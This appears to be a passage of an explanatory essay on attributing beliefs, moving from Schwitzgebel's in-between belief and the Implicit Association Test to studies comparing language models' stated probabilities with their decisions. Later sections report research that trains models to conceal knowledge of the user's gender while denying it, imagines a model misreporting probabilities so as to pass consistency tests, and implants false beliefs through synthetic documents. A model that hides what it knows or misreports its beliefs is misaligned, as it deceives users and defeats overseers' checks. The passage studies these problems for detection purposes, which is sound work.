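Someone who shares Hunter's view could reply that Juliet's unguarded reactions deserve more weight, because they fill more of her day and she cannot easily adjust them to suit her opinion of herself. But the definition gives no reason to count a raised eyebrow for more than a campaign. Marley-Payne, who also prefers to tie belief to action, suggests that people believe things *relative to a task*. Juliet would then believe in equality for the task of debating but not for marking. This accounts for all her conduct, but it no longer gives a single answer to what she believes.

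### The case for in-between belief

Schwitzgebel concludes that Juliet has an *in-between belief*, so it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except when he has recently printed something. He can tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that the computer is stable, but he should tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. Likewise, someone predicting what Juliet will say in a debate can say that she believes in equality, and the students can say that she doesn't.

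This is different from a middling credence, since Juliet might bet heavily that the races are equally intelligent. A credence of 0.5 that Adam smokes would also misdescribe Geraldine, who is confident at lunch that he doesn't and confident at two in the morning that he does. Her belief might change between lunch and night, as Darrell Rowbottom suggested for some cases of this kind. Schwitzgebel objects that this doesn't tell us what she believes while she is working on a client's account and not thinking about Adam.

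His explanation depends on distinguishing *judging* something, which is an event, from *believing* it, which on his account is a lasting readiness. The readiness usually follows the judgement at once, as when someone hears that a department has a new head and starts taking forms to a different office. But a person can judge with complete conviction that the races are equal, or that her family matters more than her work, and still take years to bring her habits into line.

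A contrary reaction does not always make a belief in-between. Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that the trembling visitor on the walkway believes the glass is solid, because his trembling is a narrow exception. Juliet's reactions are broader and extend to her conclusions about who deserves a job and why a student failed.

One drawback of this verdict is that it implies people can know things they do not fully believe. Ben knows that the bridge is closed because he read the email, but he is somewhere between believing it and not. Schwitzgebel suggests that knowledge may be more like a capacity and belief more like a tendency. Ben can answer correctly, even though he doesn't tend to act accordingly. In an early survey that Schwitzgebel cites, most undergraduates agreed that someone can know something without believing it.

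Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also argue that the verdict groups together cases with quite different causes. A man who can recall an old friend's name only with a hint has trouble retrieving information he still has, whereas Geraldine's trouble has a different cause. Schwitzgebel can answer that describing the pattern doesn't prevent anyone from asking what causes it, and he explicitly says that it opens the way to such research. He denies only that, once the causes are known, some further fact would remain about what Geraldine *really* believes.

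### The case for two contradictory beliefs

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. On their view, the mind stores beliefs in separate *fragments*, which can contradict each other because nothing brings them together. In a well-known example, David Lewis had believed that Nassau Street ran north–south and was parallel to the railroad, but also that the railroad ran east–west. Juliet's speech and conscious planning would draw on one fragment, and her quick reactions on another.

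Schwitzgebel replies that saying Juliet believes both things is confusing until someone specifies the respects in which she acts on each. He thinks the claim that she has two beliefs adds nothing after that. He also asks how the parts of her mind would communicate, and how much they would duplicate each other. Marley-Payne doubts that two fragments would be enough, since a person's snap judgements, considered judgements, mental images and unconscious actions can all conflict.

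Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that their claim is about what the mind stores, and that researchers could detect the difference. Suppose Geraldine has stored the belief that Adam smokes, but something stops her from retrieving it at lunch. The right prompt should then bring it back quickly, without new evidence. If she instead has to work it out each time from his eyes and excuses, she should be slower, and she should fail when those clues are missing. The theory's weakness is that observers can explain any inconsistency by adding another fragment, so they need independent evidence that the fragment exists.

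Representationalists also disagree with one another about Juliet. Moore and Botterill, who discuss a version in which she says all races are equally beautiful, think she has only one ordinary belief on the subject. They think her reactions come from information available to particular subsystems of her mind but not to consciousness. They compare this with *blindsight*, in which people with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing an object but can still walk around it. Their verdict on Juliet is close to Gendler's.

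All four verdicts are compatible with the same predictions about what Juliet will say in a debate and how she will mark. They differ mainly over which part of the pattern should be called "belief".

### How the Implicit Association Test works

Psychologists have tried to measure reactions like Juliet's directly. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the best-known test, the *Implicit Association Test* or IAT, in 1998. In a typical version, the participant sorts faces and words as fast as she can using two keys:

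1. In one round, she presses one key for white faces and good words, and the other for black faces and bad words.
2. In another round, the pairing changes, so that black faces share a key with good words and white faces share one with bad words.
3. The researcher compares her speed and accuracy in the two rounds. If she does better in the first, the score indicates that she associates white people with good things more strongly than black people.

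Other versions replace good and bad with stereotyped traits, such as athletic and intelligent. An observer studying Juliet would need one of these versions, because her professed belief is about intelligence and a good-or-bad test measures liking. On average, scores on implicit measures correlate at only 0.24 with what people say about the same attitude.

A score also contains a good deal of error. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, found that only 20% of the studies they reviewed reported how consistent the implicit measure was within a single sitting. From those figures, they estimated an average consistency of about 0.71, compared with 0.81 for questionnaires, on a scale where 1 means no error.

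Consistency between sittings matters more for attributing a lasting belief, and critics have long complained that it is low. If the correlation between two sittings were 0.5, a woman who scored higher than 84% of people would have about a 28% chance of scoring below average a month later, even if nothing about her had changed.

### How well scores predict behaviour

*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis by Greenwald and colleagues, combined the results of 122 research reports on topics from voting to shopping. On average, scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) had a correlation of 0.27 with behaviour or other outcomes, while self-reports had a correlation of 0.36 with the same kinds of outcome. In studies of black and white Americans, the average correlation for the IAT was about 0.24.

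Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, found a correlation of only about 0.15 for race and ethnicity, and concluded that the IAT gives little insight into who will discriminate. Greenwald (2015) attributed most of the difference to which results each team had counted. Oswald and colleagues had included correlations that nobody had a theoretical reason to expect, which Greenwald's team had left out. Leaving them out keeps irrelevant comparisons from diluting the average, but it relies on researchers' predictions, which can introduce bias.

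Kurdi and colleagues had far more data, from 217 reports and 36,071 participants. The results varied so much that they thought any single average would be misleading. They expected most correlations to fall between −0.14 and 0.32. The average correlation was 0.37 in 13 studies that used a standard IAT, matched it closely to the behaviour and met several other conditions, and 0.02 in six studies that did badly on these criteria.

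Researchers have found that the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predicted controlled behaviour about as well as spontaneous behaviour. This is a problem for using the test to separate aliefs from beliefs, because aliefs should mainly affect what people do without thinking.

For each of these correlations, the table shows how often someone with an above-average IAT score would also show above-average bias in behaviour, assuming that scores and behaviour both follow bell curves. With no correlation, the figure would be 50%.

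| Source | Correlation | Above-average scorers who show above-average bias | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurdi and colleagues, 13 well-matched studies | 0.37 | 62% | 1.6 |
| Greenwald and colleagues, black and white Americans | 0.24 | 58% | 1.4 |
| Oswald and colleagues, race and ethnicity | 0.15 | 55% | 1.2 |
| Kurdi and colleagues, six poorly matched studies | 0.02 | 51% | 1.0 |

### Changing scores without changing behaviour

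A correlation doesn't show that what the test measures causes the behaviour. If what it measures did cause the behaviour, changing people's scores should change what they do. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) covers 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that tried to change scores on the IAT and similar tests.

Many of the procedures changed the scores, though the effects were small. For example, giving people a goal of being less biased lowered their scores by about 0.29 standard deviations. But the procedures generally had only trivial effects on behaviour. In the 63 samples with enough data, Forscher and colleagues found no sign that a procedure affected behaviour *by* changing the scores. Procedures that made participants feel threatened had the largest effect on behaviour, about 0.39 standard deviations, but almost no effect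 on the scores.

This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that a reaction-time score measures a hidden belief that drives conduct. Forscher and colleagues accept that measurement problems may have hidden a real effect. Most of the studies used a single short session, and Calvin Lai, a co-author, told Medical Xpress (2019) that they also relied heavily on university students. A half-hour exercise that briefly changes how fast someone sorts words might not change whatever years of experience have produced.

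Defenders of the test also argue that small correlations can matter. Fuller (2021), in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, points out that the correlation between taking ibuprofen and relief from headache is only about 0.14, yet people still consider ibuprofen useful. He claims that the scores correlate with differences in behaviour large enough to matter, but does not claim to have shown that implicit bias causes discrimination.

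That is a good argument about large groups. At a correlation of 0.15, about 5,480 of 10,000 managers with above-average scores would show above-average bias, compared with 4,520 of 10,000 with below-average scores. The difference of 960 could affect many job applicants. But someone who assumed that a given manager from the first group was more biased than average would be wrong about 45% of the time.

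### How much weight a score can bear

An IAT score should therefore carry very little weight in judging what one person believes. Even the most favourable likelihood ratio in the table, 1.6, would raise a prior of 0.5 only to 0.62. That is the probability that the person behaves in a more biased way than average, and the observer would still have to infer a belief from the behaviour. People may also associate a group with a stereotype because they have heard it often, without believing it.

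Schwitzgebel also gives the test a modest role. He thinks a biased score may not be enough to show that someone is like Juliet, but may cast doubt on how deep the person's commitment to equality goes. A score can give an observer a reason to look more carefully at someone's conduct, but it can't substitute for doing so.

Juliet's department could learn more from her marking. Suppose it gives her 20 pairs of equally good essays. In each pair, it randomly assigns a name that suggests a white student to one essay and a name that suggests a black student to the other. If the names made no difference, she would prefer the "white" essay in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time. Such a result would be much stronger evidence than a reaction time, because it concerns her judgements of intelligence in a setting where they matter.

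### When to report the pattern instead of a belief

An observer can attribute a single belief when the exceptions are narrow or have an ordinary explanation. The visitor on the walkway, for example, believes he is safe. Ben believes the bridge is closed if he takes the old route once, while half asleep, and the new one for the rest of the month.

An observer should report a split when a person's sincere statements conflict with several different kinds of conduct, and the conflict continues after a reminder. The report should describe what the person does in which situations. For Juliet, it might read: "She argues for racial equality whenever the subject comes up and has voted for fairer marking rules. She gives lower marks to essays with names that suggest a black student, and still did so after a colleague pointed it out." A reader can predict more from this than from "she believes in equality"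 or "she is secretly racist".

The observer should not average words and conduct into a moderate credence. For Geraldine, that would wrongly predict hesitation both at lunch and when Adam comes home. Giving dates also helps, because the disagreement may be a stage in learning or forgetting. Ben's may disappear within a week, once he has come to the closed bridge a few times.

When someone needs a yes or no answer about whether a person holds a belief, the answer should depend on the conduct that matters to the decision at hand. Someone choosing a speaker to defend racial equality can treat Juliet as believing in it. A department deciding whether she should see students' names on the essays she marks should go by how she marks.

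## Comparing a language model's reported beliefs with its decisions

Juliet's department can compare what she says about race with how she marks essays. Researchers can make a similar comparison with a language model by asking it how probable something is, then giving it a decision that ought to depend on the answer. They can also ask it the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations, so that one answer doesn't affect the next. This is impossible with Juliet, or with the players who gave less to a shared pot after guessing what others would give.

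Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has any beliefs to report. Researchers can run these tests without settling that question.

### The dispute over belief in language models

A language model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. They then usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly.

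Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal states that represent the world. One example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a second program, called a *probe*, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

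Goldstein and Levinstein think that belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and that the evidence is inconclusive on whether language models have them. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, may plan a repair, test it and try again when it fails, so it is natural to say that it believes the fault is in a certain file. But its goals come from the user, and a small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

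Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, find evidence of belief in how models use names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably nobody had used it for him before. A library can only pass on names that people have already used, so the model's behaviour is easier to explain if it intended the new name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, such a good explanation is direct evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that models have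 beliefs and intentions.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that nothing settles what a language model's words mean, because the model has no intentions of the kind a speaker has. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", for example, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A model's training rewards it only for predicting tokens. If it has any implicit beliefs, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think these are about the statistical correlations between tokens, not about bats or windows.

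Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar argument by pointing out that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. Othello-GPT supports this point, since it was trained only to predict moves, yet it kept track of the board. This doesn't show that Othello-GPT *believed* that a square was black, because an internal state can carry information without guiding action the way beliefs do.

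The answer also depends on the theory of belief and the kind of system. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses *language agents*, which combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that interpretationists should say it has beliefs and desires. Schwitzgebel's account includes feelings in the stereotype of a belief, so on that account the agent could be at most a borderline case unless it is conscious.

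An observer can check whether a model's decisions fit the probabilities it reports. If they do, the reports help explain and predict what the model does, whether or not philosophers decide that they express beliefs.

### When a decision reveals more than a report

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests. One, the *sufficiency test*, checks whether a reported probability captures everything the agent knows that is relevant to its decision.

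Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of heart disease for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have it. In separate conversations, it diagnoses 40 of the patients as ill and 60 as well. If these diagnoses differ only because the model chooses partly at random, about 30% of each group should have the disease, since random choices are unrelated to who is ill. If instead 45% of the patients it called ill have the disease, and only 20% of those it called well, its diagnoses carry information that its reported probabilities leave out.

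Written as a formula, the condition is:

P(ill | report, action) = P(ill | report)

The left side is the probability that a patient is ill given both the model's report and its action, and the right side is the probability given the report alone. The test does not require the report to be accurate. A model that reported a 0.3 probability of illness for patients who were ill 60% of the time could still pass, because it might be sincerely mistaken.

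The *monotonicity test* checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. If a model could only diagnose patients as ill or well, the share it called ill should never fall as its reports went up. Yamin and colleagues also let models defer, or decline to make a diagnosis, so they needed a rule for three actions:

1. They sort the cases into five groups, from the lowest reported probabilities to the highest.
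2. They work out how often the model chose each action in each group.
3. They give each action a score from 0 to 1 for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. For example, "ill" might score 1, deferring 0.5 and "well" 0.
4. They check whether the average score rises from each group to the next.

Suppose that in one group the model answers "ill" 10% of the time, defers 20% of the time and answers "well" 70% of the time. If these actions score 1, 0.5 and 0, the average score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the figures in the next group are 30%, 20% and 50%, the average rises to 0.4. The researchers do not know how the model values each action, so they search for any set of scores under which the average never falls from one group to the next. The model fails only if no such set exists.

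### What the tests assume

Neither test requires the researchers to know the model's preferences. This is an advantage over paying for accurate answers, since it is unclear what would count as payment to a language model. Yamin and colleagues also allow for an agent that makes random mistakes or dislikes risk.

Yamin and colleagues assume that the model's preferences depend only on its action and on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, any behaviour would be consistent with the model's reported beliefs. A researcher could say that the model values giving each patient the diagnosis it gave, just as Karl might value carrying his umbrella for its own sake. Bryan Wilder, a co-author of the study, argues in his blog post *do llms have beliefs* that an observer must therefore use some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe.

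### Sixteen combinations of model and task

Yamin and colleagues used four medical tasks. Two, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real patient records. The other two, on babies and children with a fever or unexplained crying, used cases drawn from statistical models that a pediatrics expert had built. For each task, the researchers took 200 cases and repeated their questions five times. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout.

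All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed the sufficiency test. To see how much the reports had left out, the researchers trained a program to predict which patients were ill, first using only the model's report, then using the report and the model's action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the program's error, and on how many of the four tasks each model clearly passed the monotonicity test.

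| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the action | Clear passes on monotonicity | Unclear | Clear failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the action did not reliably improve the predictions in half of the 16 combinations, so some of the failures were too small to matter much. The failures were larger for heart disease, where adding the action reduced the error by 16% on average, and for Llama on diabetes, where it probably reduced the error by between 21% and 39%. A doctor who used Llama's reported probabilities to understand its diabetes diagnoses would miss much of what influenced them.

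Monotonicity clearly failed only for Llama on fever. Llama's reports also changed much more than the other models' when the researchers said they would score its answer with a quadratic penalty, a proper scoring rule. The other models' answers changed about as much as when the researchers just asked again.

### Why passing does not prove honesty

Yamin and colleagues proved that an agent passes both tests if and only if some near-rational agent could hold the reported belief and act the same way. So an observer who sees only reports and decisions, and assumes nothing about what the agent wants, cannot test the reports any further within this framework.

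They describe passing the tests as closer to failing to disprove a report than to proving that the model holds the belief. The tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. Suppose a model secretly halved every probability before reporting it. A report of 0.3 would stand for a belief of 0.6, so the reports would still contain all the information in the model's beliefs, and its diagnoses would still shift steadily as the reports rose. The model would pass both tests, even though its reports would mislead anyone who relied on them.

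A model that always preferred the wrong diagnosis could also pass, because the researchers allow any set of scores. An observer would need evidence about the model's aims to notice the problem.

### Inferring one hidden number from many answers

A single reported probability may be a poor measurement of a belief, just as a person may answer one survey question carelessly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask each model 16 questions about every case and treat the belief as a hidden number that affects all the answers. If the model acts as though it has a belief, an observer should be able to infer the number from some answers and use it to predict the others.

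Their study, from September 2026, used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a real patient's profile, with details such as age, blood pressure history and weight, and decides whether to recommend screening.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a transcript from one innocent player's point of view and decides whether to vote against a certain player.
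- **Social science.** The model reads a description of a survey experiment and predicts which of two groups had the higher average result.

Three of the 16 questions ask how likely something is, for example as a number or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for decisions. The researchers call the hidden number *z*, and it runs from 0 to 1 like a credence. For each yes-or-no decision, they assume that:

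log odds of choosing yes = α + β × log odds of *z*

The odds of something with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and α helps set the threshold at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. If the threshold is 0.2 and β is 3, a model whose hidden number is 0.3 would say yes 83% of the time, and one whose hidden number is 0.1 would say yes 8% of the time. With the same threshold and β at 1, these figures would be 63% and 31%, so an observer could predict the model's decisions much less reliably.

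The formula is deliberately simple because a complicated enough one could encode any pattern of answers in one number, and a good fit would then show nothing about belief. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes yes more likely. They also tried two hidden numbers or a more flexible curve, but neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

### How well the hidden number predicts

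Smolin and Wilder tested nine models. They inferred the hidden number from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their choices depended only loosely on the hidden number.

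A statistical program might do this by learning how a model usually answers each type of question. The researchers therefore also predicted answers to types of question, and in domains, that they had not used to fit their program. For example, they fitted the formula to kidney disease and Werewolf and then predicted decisions about social science experiments. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the weaker ones. This is some of the best evidence that treating a model as having beliefs tells an observer more than a record of its habits would.

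The 16 questions were also largely unnecessary for the strongest models. For the best of them, one reported probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers, measured as improvement over guessing. For example, guessing would put 50% of cases in the right order. If all the answers ordered 90% correctly and the single report ordered 87% correctly, the report would recover 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, of the improvement.

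These results may be compatible with the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, because a report can leave out a detectable amount of information and still predict most of what a model does. Smolin and Wilder also used some newer models, and for the most capable ones, the decisions revealed little about the truth beyond what the hidden number contained.

### Turning a bet into a threshold

Some of the decisions were bets. Suppose a model can gain *r* points if a patient has kidney disease and lose 1 point if not. If its credence in the disease is *p*, the expected value of the bet is:

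*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × 1 = *p*(*r* + 1) − 1

This is positive if *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1), so a model that maximizes its average score should accept the bet above that threshold. The researchers also presented the same choice in two other ways. In one, they told the model to screen patients above a certain probability, and in the other, they told it how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

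| Points gained if right (1 lost if wrong) | Equivalent cost of missing a sick patient | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times that of needless screening | 33.3% |
| 4 | 4 times | 20% |
| 9 | 9 times | 10% |
| 19 | 19 times | 5% |

A model with a credence of 0.15 should accept the bets that pay 9 or 19 points and refuse those that pay 2 or 4. It should make the same choices when the question is about screening.

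Smolin and Wilder compared these thresholds with the ones that models used, and plotted the results for three models. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to following the instructions, and its thresholds varied little with the wording. Weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent questions. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form, which might reflect dislike of risk.

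### Bets that contradict a report

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, also tested models with bets, checking whether the models bet in the direction of the probabilities they had given. The models' reports and actions were often inconsistent.

A mismatch between a model's reported beliefs and its decisions can have two causes. Suppose a model says that an event is 60% likely but refuses a bet that pays 2 to 1, which is worth taking at any probability above 33.3%. Its bets may be unrelated to its reports, or it may reliably accept such bets once its credence passes 70%. In the second case, the model has a usable degree of belief but does not convert it correctly into a decision, and an observer who knew about the higher threshold could still infer its belief from its bets. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models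 sometimes fitted this second description.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a related problem in which models could often state their uncertainty accurately but acted as if mistakes had almost no consequences, even when the penalties were severe. The models may have had accurate beliefs but given the penalties too little weight. The tests by Yamin and colleagues would not necessarily detect this, because they make no assumption about which outcomes a model prefers. Someone who lets a model make risky decisions needs to check both its beliefs and its response to penalties.

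### Probabilities that do not fit together

A model's reported probabilities can also contradict one another. If a model reports a 0.3 probability that a test will be positive, and a probability of illness of 0.6 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one, then the probability of illness it reports before the test should be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.25. Yamin and colleagues found that models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical program did. Models that did well on the decision tests were not reliably better at following it.

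Chacha Chen and colleagues argued in 2026 that language models are not consistently Bayesian, meaning that their stated probabilities do not always change with new evidence as Bayes' rule requires. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) found that probabilities from different conversations often broke basic rules, such as the requirement that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Within one conversation, stronger models mostly followed the rules. But models that answered without reasoning first still updated badly, even in a simple setting where the researchers could calculate the right answer exactly.

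*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated during games with estimates of their beliefs based on their internal activity. Early in a game, the internal estimates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated beliefs did, but both deteriorated as the game went on.

Models may have beliefs despite these failures. People's probability judgements also break the rules, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and few philosophers conclude that people believe nothing. But because of these failures, an observer who calculates one of a model's credences from several others should not assume that the model's actual credence matches the result.

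### Whose belief the tests measure

If probabilities differ between conversations, a researcher may not know whose belief they have measured. A *model* is a fixed set of learned numerical weights, which thousands of people may use at once. An *instance* is the model together with the text of one conversation. A *persona* is a character the model takes on, such as a cheerful assistant or, at a user's request, a Victorian doctor who blames cholera on bad air.

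Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask what, if anything, in a language model is a mind. They think there are three strong candidates: the instance, a persona within one instance, and a persona that belongs to the model as a whole. Their argument for the instance is that a model's internal processing connects earlier and later parts of a conversation in a way that resembles the connections within a person's mind. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that treating each conversation as a separate agent could also answer the objection about instability, because an instance that plays chess need not share the aims of one that writes poetry.

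Smolin and Wilder measured how much the distinction matters in practice. They used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases in each domain:

1. They asked the model to reason about a case, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf, without asking it to settle on a number.
2. They repeated this to get five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case.
3. They continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 25 probabilities per case.

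About half of the variation among the probabilities the model reported for a single case depended on the reasoning it had already written. For example, the model might report probabilities of around 0.6 after reasoning mostly about a player's evasive answers, but around 0.3 after reasoning mostly about her voting record. Two instances of the model can therefore form different beliefs from the same evidence.

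But the instances also had a lot in common. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning could still help predict a decision that followed another, although answers that followed the same reasoning as the decision usually predicted it better. It makes sense to attribute a belief to the model if it appears across many fresh conversations, and to the instance if it appears only after a particular line of reasoning.

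This complicates the sufficiency test, because Yamin and colleagues asked for the report and the decision in separate conversations. The instance that made a diagnosis may have noticed a symptom that the instance reporting the probability overlooked. The decision would then contain information missing from the report, even if neither instance withheld anything. A researcher could check this by letting a model reason about a patient once, copying the conversation, and asking for a probability in one copy and a diagnosis in the other.

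## Finding beliefs a language model acts on but does not state

The tests by Yamin and colleagues would miss a model that halved every probability before reporting it. To test whether a method can detect a hidden belief, researchers need a model whose hidden belief they already know, which they can create through training.

### A model that conceals what it knows about the user

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, to answer as if it knew the user's gender while denying that it knew. They made one version for each gender. For the version that treats every user as a woman, the training worked as follows:

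1. The researchers prepared 500 examples in which users ask questions about themselves, on topics such as health and lifestyle, and the replies suit a woman. No example states the user's gender, so the model had to work it out from what the replies had in common.
2. They added examples that taught the model not to reveal what it had worked out.
3. They mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, to avoid leaving artificial traces in the model's internal activity.

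When a user asked the trained model to reveal the gender "just between us", it replied that it had no information. This denial is almost no evidence about whether the model had learned the gender, because a model that had not learned it would give the same answer.

Cywiński and colleagues therefore checked whether the model *used* the knowledge. They asked it questions with two possible answers, where the right answer depends on the user's gender but the wording gives no clue to that gender. One such question might be "I'm 30. Do I need 8 or 18 milligrams of iron a day?", since American guidelines recommend 18 for most women of that age and 8 for men. The original model did about as well as guessing. The trained model did far better, scoring about as well as the original model did when told the user's gender.

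They also trained a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that appeared nowhere in its prompt or training examples. When they let it choose any word to give hints about, it tended to choose the secret one. An auditor could often recover the hidden knowledge of these models, both from what they wrote and from their internal activity.

A belief that the user is a woman explains the gender model's answers on many different topics, so those answers are less likely to be a habit than the chess player Viktor's early queen moves. The model's denial is harder to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes conditioned deception from deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks its target believes. In the paper's example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. If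 it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. The gender model's denial may be a similar learned response, so an observer can be more confident that the model has a belief about the user than that it intends to hide one.

### Implanting a false belief

An *implanted belief* is a false claim that researchers train or prompt a model to treat as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wanted to know whether models really believe such claims or only repeat them. They measured what they call *belief depth* by asking three questions:

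- Does the model use the claim in tasks that are only distantly related to it?
- Does it keep to the claim when someone challenges it?
- Does the claim look like ordinary knowledge in the model's internal activity?

One of the 24 false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). A more drastic one was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Under that law, doubling the distance between two objects would reduce the gravitational force between them to an eighth, but it actually falls to a quarter.

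The researchers implanted most of these claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one claim at a time. For *prompting*, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective one. For *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that supported the claim, such as news articles and textbook passages, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried editing the model's weights directly, but this worked badly throughout and often changed one consequence of a claim without changing the others.

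| | Prompting | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in distant tasks | Usually, but less for the most absurd claims | Usually, but less for the most absurd claims |
| Keeps to it under challenge | Often gives it up | Usually, except for some of the most absurd claims |
| Looks true to a standard probe | Usually | Usually, except for the most absurd claims |
| Looks true to a stricter probe | No | Only for the most plausible claims |

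A model that had only learned to repeat "450" could answer a direct question about cakes, so Slocum and colleagues asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery kitchen, an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget and similar things. The claim affects the budget only through several steps, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner and need more repairs. The belief about gravity affected an even more distant topic, a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

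### What happens under challenge

Prompted models did well on the distant tasks, so those tasks alone would have suggested that they believed the claims. The difference appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while models that had learned it from documents usually defended it and often tried to persuade their opponent.

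Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, for example, wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still concluded that 450°F was best. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training does not encourage models to question deeply held beliefs.

The gravity claim held up less well. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could recognise the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage stating it. This resembles Schwitzgebel's cases of in-between belief. As with Juliet, an observer should describe both behaviours, because an observer who said only that the model believes in the inverse cube law would wrongly predict how it criticises the passage.

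### Whether the claim looks true inside

The researchers also trained probes on the model's internal activity to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. These probes usually classified the implanted false claim as true and the real fact as false. This happened after prompting as well as after training on documents, so standard probes do not explain why prompted models gave way so easily.

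In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and chose 20 other facts that they did not implant. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents, such as invented news from after its original training.

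A model may believe an implanted claim even if a probe can distinguish that claim from ordinary knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference. Similarly, someone might remember a fact from a sensational newspaper differently from one in a textbook and believe both.

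### Making a model believe its prompt

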